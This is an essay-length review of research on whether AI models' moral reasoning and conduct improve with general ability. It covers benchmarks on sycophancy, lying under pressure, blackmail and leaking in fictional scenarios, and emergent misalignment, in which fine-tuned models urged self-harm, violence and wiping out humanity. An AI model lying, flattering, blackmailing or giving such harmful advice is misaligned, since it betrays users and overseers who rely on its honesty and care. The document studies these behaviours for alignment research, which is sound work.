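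Programs can check many answers in mathematics, but not an essay on whether a delivery target justifies long night shifts. People can rate the essay, but their ratings teach a model what raters approve of, and if most raters are wrong about something, the model will learn their mistake. A model could therefore use one kind of reasoning for everything and still be much better at mathematics than at moral reflection, because it has had much better practice at mathematics.

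The computer engineer Wei Dai made the best-known version of this argument, which concerns philosophy in general. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compares philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators at the time could produce beautiful landscapes but gave people six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, and so is good philosophy. But anyone can see that a hand has too many fingers, and developers can photograph more hands, while it is hard to produce more good philosophy or tell whether philosophy is good. Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, as he would expect for a problem with quick feedback.

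In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai suggests that philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, which people fall back on when they have no established method. In his view, its great drawback is slowness, because there may be no fixed number of objections and replies that would settle every question. He does not think that philosophers use a special faculty, so his pessimism about AI is compatible with the general-reasoning view.

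The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned this pessimism in a discussion of Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Shah expected AI systems to have roughly the same profile of abilities as humans, because the process that produced them seemed likely to resemble human development. If anything, he thought philosophy might gain more than other fields, since there is a lot of philosophical writing to learn from and humans are "just barely" capable of making progress in it. Dai replied that science has even more writing and can also test its ideas by experiment, so developers can push a system hard in science and still notice if it goes wrong. He added that they might also spend more on technical abilities because customers want them. Shah called his own intuitions fragile, and his expectation of a human-like profile now looks wrong, since few humans have a profile like that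 of a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions between those of most undergraduates and those of doctoral students. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the models are much weaker in philosophy than in mathematics.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, is more optimistic than Dai about AI systems' ability to do good philosophy. He thinks they will probably develop this ability by default as they overtake humans in general, though perhaps later than we would like. He worries more about their disposition, meaning whether they will actually reason in ways people would endorse on reflection. This concern resembles the motivation form of the separate-faculty view.

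But Carlsmith agrees that ethics is unusually hard to check. Forecasters can't yet test a prediction about 2040, but they can practise on shorter-term predictions and count how many come true. In ethics, people can find out where opinion is settling, but this doesn't show whether that opinion is right. In his example, a very capable system might foresee that people would call its conduct acceptable under one description and manipulative under another, but it could not find out which was correct just by asking them. He also comes close to the inputs form in suspecting that good moral reasoning may depend partly on habits peculiar to humans. If so, a system would need to absorb those habits in something like the way people absorb a culture, and it would not get them from practising mathematics.

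In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai objected that feedback from human experts is slow and expensive, and that a system might look competent at philosophy without having learned everything that matters. He mainly fears that AI systems will overtake humans in most areas while the systems' philosophy is still poor or distorted, and that by then it may be too late to stop and fix it. A commenter on his earlier post about hands thought that existing philosophical writing and human ratings might be enough, and that people would not hand over power to systems they knew to be incompetent. That reassurance depends on people recognising the incompetence, which Dai doubts they can do.

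*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that the methods of philosophy differ from those of the sciences no more than the sciences' methods differ from one another. If he is right, philosophy is less unusual than Dai thinks, and AI systems that could do the work of scientists should also be able to do the work of philosophers. The post nevertheless rates Dai's view as more likely to be right.

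Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for choosing which AI system to consult on moral questions when there is no answer key. Developers would build several systems that reason differently. For example, some might trust intuitions about particular cases, while others might prefer simple theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and put moral questions to the one that did best. The plan assumes that whatever makes a system reason well about those subjects also makes it reason well about morality. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it could fail if moral questions also require the right starting intuitions. In that case, the developers might select an excellent reasoner with the starting views of Ben, the manager who reasoned his way out of caring about his drivers.

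If the missing-answer-key explanation is right, models should be just as weak on non-moral questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether time really passes or whether a novel is any good. They should be stronger on the parts of ethics that people can check, such as whether two of a company's principles contradict each other. The explanation would not account for a model that did well on the philosophy of time but badly on equally disputed questions in ethics. It also would not account for a model that correctly judged its own conduct to be wrong and carried on, because that model would already have the right answer.

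## Whether moral ability rises with general ability in AI systems

Ren, Basart and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that more capable language models scored better on moral knowledge but worse on two tests of conduct. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in general ability as progress in safety. They suspected that many safety tests mostly measured general ability, so they checked how closely safety scores rose with general ability scores.

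To score general ability, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that the results had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model:

general score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>12</sub>.

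Each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one test, each *w* is that test's weight, and the squared weights add up to 1. This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across the 12 tests. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, as assumed in the one-factor model.

Ren and colleagues compared the general score with each moral score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They reversed the scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer conduct. A negative correlation therefore means conduct got worse as ability rose.

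| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what matters morally in everyday situations | 0.822 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm while playing text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.668 |

The figure for ETHICS is high even compared with the correlations among general tests, which averaged 0.675. Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while the other two tests measure tendencies to behave in certain ways.

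This is roughly what the motivation form of the separate-faculty view predicts, but there are other explanations. The models' MACHIAVELLI scores differed little, so the correlation may reflect small differences in conduct. A weak model may also play the games too badly to do much harm. More capable models may be more sycophantic because they have learned better what human raters like to hear. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was almost the same (−0.656) among base models, which have not been fine-tuned into chat assistants.

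### Conduct in newer models

Several of the same researchers then measured honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They asked models about facts while giving them a reason to lie, then asked about the same facts neutrally to find out what the models believed. They counted the first answer as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate about facts (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 percent of cases and Grok 2 in 63 percent. The researchers think honesty depends on design decisions and fine-tuning as well as on general ability.

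More recent results make it doubtful that conduct generally gets worse with ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured ability with two knowledge tests, one of graduate-level science questions. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, ability correlated at 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they extended the blackmail test to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. Among the 19 added models alone, it was 0.07. These samples are too small to show that the relationship has changed, but the results give little support to a strong claim in either direction.

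After Wang and colleagues adjusted for ability, the company that built a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the remaining variation in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. These figures are rough because each company contributed only a few models, but they are what one would expect if conduct depends heavily on training.

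Recognising bad conduct seems to be more closely tied to general ability than avoiding it is. In R-Judge, one of the tests Wang and colleagues used, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on the broader knowledge test.

But some of these scores are misleading. On R-Judge's usual measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models. Another test, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. The small Llama 3.1 8B got the best AgentHarm score among 18 models, possibly because it was less able to do harm rather than less willing.

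Larger models also come closer to average human opinion, though slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one group or another. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as age, number of people and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto estimated how much each factor affected a model's choices and measured the distance between that pattern and the average human one. The distance fell with size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), approximately as

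distance ∝ size<sup>−0.10</sup>.

A model ten times as large would therefore have about 79 percent (10<sup>−0.10</sup>) of the distance. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 (2<sup>10</sup>) times as large. A smaller distance means closer agreement with people, which is not the same as better moral judgment. One of the nine factors is social status, so if people preferred to save characters of high status, a model would score better by sharing that preference.

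A model may also agree with people's verdicts without responding to the same details. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared how people's and models' answers shifted when researchers added details to a case. Models that agreed with people about the original cases often, but not always, shifted in similar ways. One small model's shifts matched people's well, even though its answers to the original cases matched theirs poorly.

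### Grading the reasoning

A model's reasoning may reveal more than its verdicts. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to decide what to do itself. The 23,018 criteria cover matters such as identifying a relevant consideration, explaining how considerations bear on one another and avoiding harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and negative weights are for things that a good answer would avoid. The score for a scenario is

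score = Σ *r*|*p*| / Σ |*p*|,

where *p* is the weight of a criterion and *r* is 1 if the answer satisfies it and −1 if not. An answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes.

Suppose the criteria for a question about the logistics company are to consider the drivers' injuries (weight 3), their pay (2) and the customers' needs (1), and not to suggest hiding crash reports (−3). An answer that covers the injuries and the customers, leaves out pay and does not suggest hiding anything scores (3 − 2 + 1 + 3)/9, or about 0.56. This is 78 on a scale from 0 to 100, because the answer met criteria worth 7 of the 9 points. When Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, the average score by this formula was about 0.54, well short of the maximum of 1.

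The researchers then used a language model to grade the written thinking of 14 reasoning models on 500 of the scenarios. The scores had almost no relationship with results on four well-known tests of user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and coding, with correlations from −0.245 to 0.216. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does very well in mathematics and coding, satisfied only 27 percent of the criteria for integrating moral considerations logically, compared with 65 percent for Qwen3-235B. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers could see Qwen's full thinking, while companies such as Google tend to release only summaries.

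In all five model families that Chiu and colleagues compared, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. But smaller models tended to write out more of their thinking, which gave them more chances to satisfy a scoring criterion. When they corrected for length, Chiu and colleagues found that the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

### What 14 models can show

If general tests really can't predict moral reasoning, that is evidence against the general-reasoning view. But a correlation based on 14 models is very imprecise. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to

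*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. For *r* = 0.216 and *n* = 14, *z* is 0.219 and the standard error is 0.302. The 95 percent interval for *z* is 0.219 ± 1.96 × 0.302, or −0.37 to 0.81. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is −0.36 to 0.67.

The top of that range is about the same as the average correlation between the general tests in *Safetywashing*. So the result is compatible with moral reasoning being as closely tied to general ability as tests of common sense and mathematics are to each other, but also with a moderate negative relationship. With a correlation of 0.216, the study would need at least 83 models for the interval to exclude zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the range indicates, because the calculation treats the models as independent and several came from the same company.

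Wang and colleagues found that a correlation across only seven models can be misleading. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

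### Moral reasoning or shared knowledge?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are, because a good moral analysis need not mention every relevant consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task of writing criteria for judging other people's answers. A language model then checked how much of the experts' criteria each model's list covered. The table gives the results for 100 scenarios, along with the scores for the models' ordinary answers.

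| Model | Experts' criteria covered by the model's list | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

Models' lists also included relevant points that the experts had left out. In a comparison of 11 models on 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in the experts'. Models and experts were about equal on consequences and harms. Much of the models' surplus was general advice about framing the dilemma fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that philosophers might not count all of this as moral considerations.

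They also found that 44 percent of the experts' criteria broke MoReBench's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than MoReBench suggested. That may be right, but their results are poor evidence that moral reasoning rises with general ability. LLaMA 3.2 3B is a tiny model and far worse at mathematics than GPT-5.4, but its list covered nearly as much of the experts' criteria. If the task depended on the ability that separates these two models, the gap in coverage should have been much larger. The task probably measures mainly moral knowledge, which even small models learn from human writing.

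For the ordinary answers, however, the three frontier models scored 10 to 18 points higher than the four small ones. Organising considerations into an argument may need more general ability than listing them. But two newer small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 69.7 and 72.4 on the full set of 500 scenarios before any rewriting, about as well as the frontier models. This suggests that the older small models did worse mainly because of how developers had trained them rather than because of their size.

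Rewriting the criteria may also have removed some of the reasoning from the test. Some of the original criteria required an answer to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the argument. Zhu and Lazar think such criteria demand too much at once. But explaining how a consideration affects an argument is a large part of weighing it, and a test that requires less of this will be easier for a model that can only identify considerations. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't check whether a model's recommendation follows from its own analysis.

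### Principled reasons and ordinary choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for mismatches between what models argued and what they chose. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. Other language models then assigned more than 600 answers to Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, placing 86 percent in the two highest stages, which only about 20 percent of people typically reach.

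Larger models tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.52), but the differences were small. Ministral 8B had an average stage of 5.17, compared with 5.22 for GPT-4o, and size accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in scores. As with the lists of criteria, small models could produce most of what scored well on the test.

In most models, the reasons and the choices were broadly consistent. But some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stage 3 or 4, a mismatch the researchers call "moral decoupling". It was most pronounced in mid-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout and least pronounced in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained for reasoning. The researchers suggest that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers but not to think like them.

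The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it seems because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. Someone can defend either stealing the drug or refusing to steal it at any stage, so it is doubtful that a "stage 4 choice" is a meaningful category. Kasat and colleagues also concede that their method may be circular, since developers reward models for language about rights and human dignity, and the scoring method counts the same language as a sign of mature reasoning. Their results are better evidence that models learn this language easily than that they lack the reasoning behind it.

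### Whether thinking for longer improves conduct

If models behave badly because they don't think enough, they should behave better when they think for longer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with cooperation games. In one, four players each have 100 points, which they can keep or contribute to a group project. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the four players. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, but each of the other three gets 50 too. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100.

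GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 percent when the researchers had it work through 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by 58 percent. The researchers then compared models from four companies with and without built-in reasoning.

| Models compared | Contributions without reasoning (of 100) | Contributions with reasoning (of 100) |
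|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning models' choices were also bad for them as a group. Over ten rounds, groups made up entirely of o1 earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than GPT-4o did.

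Keeping one's points in a game with strangers is not clearly wrong, so the game is not a pure test of moral conduct. The instructions also described the choice only in terms of points and did not tell the models what to aim for. In one trial, GPT-4o's last reasoning step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The models may have assumed they should earn as many points as possible for themselves, in which case extra reasoning would have made them better at doing so. That fits Häggström's view that reasoning serves whatever goal an agent already has.

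By contrast, reasoning made models more likely to recommend honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and the person praised would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the mistake. Models recommended honesty about 80 percent of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Longer reasoning generally led to more honest advice. In Gemini 3 Flash, the most advanced model in the study, reasoning helped but the amount of it made almost no difference.

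Reasoning may have made the models more honest without finding better arguments. Yuan and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning, without the final decision, and predict what the advice would be. The second model was right about 97 percent of the time when the advice was honest, but only 53 percent of the time when it was deceptive, barely better than guessing. Deceptive advice also changed much more often than honest advice when the researchers reworded the dilemma, ran the model again or added random noise to its internal calculations. The researchers suggest that honesty is a more stable state for these models, so almost any extra processing tends to move them towards it. If so, the improvement depends on tendencies the models already had from training, and a model whose stable state was deceptive might become less honest by reasoning for longer.

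Differences between the two experiments make it hard to say why reasoning had opposite effects. The honesty dilemmas presented an obvious moral conflict, while the games presented a choice about points. This difference fits the framing form, on which reasoning helps only after something has marked a question as moral. But the models in the honesty study were also giving advice, so any raise they recommended giving up was someone else's, whereas in the games they had to give up their own points.

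Longer reasoning does not always undermine cooperation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the same game with the same instructions as the other models, and still contributed in 93 of 100 trials after extended thinking. Li and Shirado did not investigate why. Its training may have led it to take the other players' earnings into account, in which case more reasoning would give it no reason to stop contributing.

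## Whether trained values can be changed while reasoning stays intact

The closest AI counterpart to a patient such as EVR is a model whose values researchers have changed by fine-tuning, because they can compare it with the original model. If fine-tuning changes the model's values but leaves its abilities intact, that is a single dissociation and evidence against Railton's conjecture that moral sensitivity would be hard to remove without seriously damaging other abilities.

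### A narrow lesson that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues came across such a case by accident when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The altered model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026.

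*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the altered model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent on a longer list of 48. Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The altered model therefore seems to have responded to what the code implied about its author's intentions, and not just to the flaws.

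In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect without code, by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model had no malicious examples to imitate.

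Further training can also undo safety training, so a model answers harmful requests it used to refuse. Emergent misalignment is stranger because the altered model gives harmful answers even when the request is harmless.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Nadaf repeated the comparison of flawed code with its educational version in a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on the flawed code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and training on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent, so the original contrast was absent and if anything reversed.

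### How much ability survives

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both conduct and ability before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets chosen to induce emergent misalignment, which gave them 104 altered models. They then used 3,202 questions to test for eight kinds of bad conduct, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out any question on the subject of the training. For each kind of conduct, they calculated

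shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. If a model deceived people in 60 percent of its answers before training and 77 percent afterwards, the shift would be 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. The researchers measured ability with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

| Model | Average shift in conduct | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
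|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Test scores for six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original values. Ministral lost the most ability and its conduct also changed the most, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But Gemma 3 4B lost nearly as much ability, and its conduct changed no more than that of Gemma 3 12B, which lost none.

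The fall in coherence is better evidence for Railton's view. All six models whose conduct changed substantially also gave less coherent answers. Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of fine-tuning, since coherence fell most in Qwen3 8B, whose conduct changed only moderately. Gemma 4 31B is the clearest case of conduct changing while reasoning stayed intact. Its shift for deception was 0.425, while its ability and coherence barely moved and its other conduct changed little. Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed, but its values may not be unusually robust, because the fine-tuning technique may have had less effect on its unusual architecture.

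These results count against the simplest reading of Railton's conjecture, that a model can't lose its good conduct without becoming much less capable. They count less against his account of learning, because the models had already acquired their abilities when researchers changed their values, as EVR had by the time of his operation. To test that account more directly, researchers could train a model from the beginning on material that rewards indifference to people, then check whether it becomes as capable as an ordinary one. The ability tests also used only short tasks that a model did alone. Since Railton ties intelligence to cooperation, he might expect the loss of ability to appear in long projects with other agents, where a model that deceived its partners would soon lose their cooperation.

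### Why the change spreads

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that had become more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one was active in ordinary text mainly when a morally dubious character was speaking, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the altered models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features were connected with sarcasm.

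This suggests an explanation for the spread. A model trained on human writing learns to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character might give bad car advice, so training the model on such advice strengthens its tendency to imitate that character, including when it answers questions about money and politics.

The change could also be reversed with little training. The researchers retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. The same number of examples of good health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, reduced them to 0.5 percent. Such quick recoveries may be partly an artefact, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes other experiments in which models at first seemed to recover almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

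One might expect a model to learn only the narrow lesson, since that is all the training requires. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is easier for the training process to find, according to a summary in Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*. A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers about code is

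3*g* + *n*,

where *g* is a change in its general disregard for harm and *n* is a change that affects only code. The 3 reflects the assumption that the model already has a strong general representation of harm, so that a small change to it has a large effect. Training needs the total to reach 1 and favours the smallest overall change, measured by *g*<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup>. The narrow solution is *g* = 0 and *n* = 1, which costs 1. But *g* = 0.3 and *n* = 0.1 also gives a total of 1, and costs only 0.1. On a question about money, where *n* has no effect, the model's tendency to give a harmful answer would still be 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. It would have become almost as harmful about money as about code, because that was the cheapest way to become harmful about code.

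Nadaf found evidence that a shared representation of this kind exists before any harmful training. In an unaltered model, the internal difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one was much the same across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked the model from using this shared component during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random component of the same size had no effect. But with the shared component blocked, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not separate learning that behaviour from becoming broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment. The broad solution may be more efficient overall, but these models apparently do not learn it first.

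Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer the main dissent in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the change spreads through similarity to the training data and not through a general evil persona. They used the model's internal representations before training to measure how close each test question was to the harmful training data. After training, closer questions drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. When they instead told models to be evil, the answers showed no consistent relationship with distance.

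Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing its own direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

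Domingues and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that a model has a single switch between good and evil. They compared pairs of altered models that did equally badly on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts on at least one kind of conduct differed by more than 0.20. A model's values probably overlap, with some much more closely connected than others.

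*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that good conduct spreads too, with models trained to behave well in one area refusing harmful requests in areas their training had left out. For example, models trained on cases of harassment also refused requests involving chemical and biological harm.

The survival of ability, which suggests separate parts, is compatible with the spread of misalignment, which suggests shared ones, because values may share a representation with one another without sharing it with reasoning. Similarly, someone who picks up a new accent changes how thousands of words sound without forgetting any grammar.

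This pattern favours the view that a model's values don't come from its general reasoning, but it doesn't show that they form a faculty with its own design. OpenAI attributes the persona features to ordinary learning about people, and Häggström could describe the altered model as the same reasoner with a different goal.

The separation may also be partly a product of safety training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that disabling a tiny share of a model's parameters greatly reduced its ability to produce harmful answers but left its general ability largely intact. Parameters they identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. But the separation was clearer in models after safety training than in earlier versions of the same models. If safety training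 creates the separation, Railton's conjecture may be closer to the truth for a model that has only learned to predict text.

### Whether altered models still know what is right

A model that gives malicious advice might now judge the advice acceptable, as the inputs form of the separate-faculty view predicts, or it might know that the advice is wrong, as the motivation form predicts.

Orgad and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that reasoning can survive a change in values. After they disabled the parameters that supported harmful answers, models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. These models became safer, so they are not examples of emergent misalignment, but the result shows that producing harmful answers and recognising harmful requests depend on partly different parts of a model. The researchers could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way, which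 makes it less likely that their technique would find a separate part for any ability they tested.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained some versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions and others on insecure code, then asked them to describe themselves. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the trivia models scored 0.71 on a test of conduct and rated themselves 0.62. The code models scored 0.39 and rated themselves 0.36. The unaltered models were close to 0 on both measures.

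A model has to retain some idea of what "harmful" means to apply the word to itself this accurately. But the trivia models had learned to give wrong answers, and they may have called themselves harmful only because they had always described themselves as harmless before. The self-ratings also became less accurate after Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the models on correct answers. The trivia models then rated themselves at 0.14, although their conduct still scored 0.43.

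In the same study, the models also answered a questionnaire about moral values such as care, equality and loyalty. The trivia models' answers shifted clearly from the unaltered models' answers, while the code models' answers shifted less and in inconsistent directions. This could mean the trivia models' moral views had changed, as the inputs form predicts. However, respondents rate how well each statement describes them, so the questionnaire measures what a model endorses more than what it knows. A con artist could truthfully say that honesty doesn't matter to him and still know that most people think fraud is wrong.

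Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a model on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, none of them harmful in content. As the mathematics answers became more obviously wrong, the share of misaligned answers the model gave to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. Its score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. Because the model now wrote wrong answers, the researchers checked its knowledge by looking at the probabilities it assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions, and it still gave the correct options higher probabilities.

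They then trained copies of the model, each on one false claim about recent events. The more strongly a copy's internal activity still favoured the truth, the more misaligned it became (the correlation across 12 claims was 0.96, with one exception left out). When the training material described a coherent world in which the false claim was true, the model came to believe the claim more and usually became less misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the model becomes misaligned by asserting what it does not believe. If so, emergent misalignment depends, at least for factual claims, on the model still representing the truth.

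This experiment concerned factual knowledge, and moral knowledge might behave differently. Researchers could find out by giving a model a test such as ETHICS before and after altering the model, and checking both its written verdicts and the probability it assigns to each possible answer. If the altered model wrote that cruelty was fine but still gave the opposite verdict a higher probability, it would have kept its moral knowledge despite behaving worse.

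Some evidence suggests that moral knowledge is deeply embedded in language models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined small models that had not been through safety training. For each of six moral themes, including care, fairness and authority, a simple classifier learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones using the model's internal activity. Each classifier defines a direction in that activity. The six directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This structure appeared early in training.

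If moral concepts overlap in larger models too, changing one could affect the others, which would help explain why misalignment spreads. But the common element might partly be emotional tone, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the comparison did not rule this out. The classifiers also show only that information about morality is present, not that the model uses it to decide what to do.

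There is also little sign that altered models reason their way back to better values, though Müller and Cannon's argument might lead one to hope they would. Some of Wang and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so they could have objected to their answers before giving them. After training that rewarded bad answers, they sometimes wrote instead that they were playing a character such as a "bad boy". This is only weak evidence against Müller and Cannon, because the models had been rewarded for bad answers and nobody had asked them to examine their goals.

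### Skill at almost any reward

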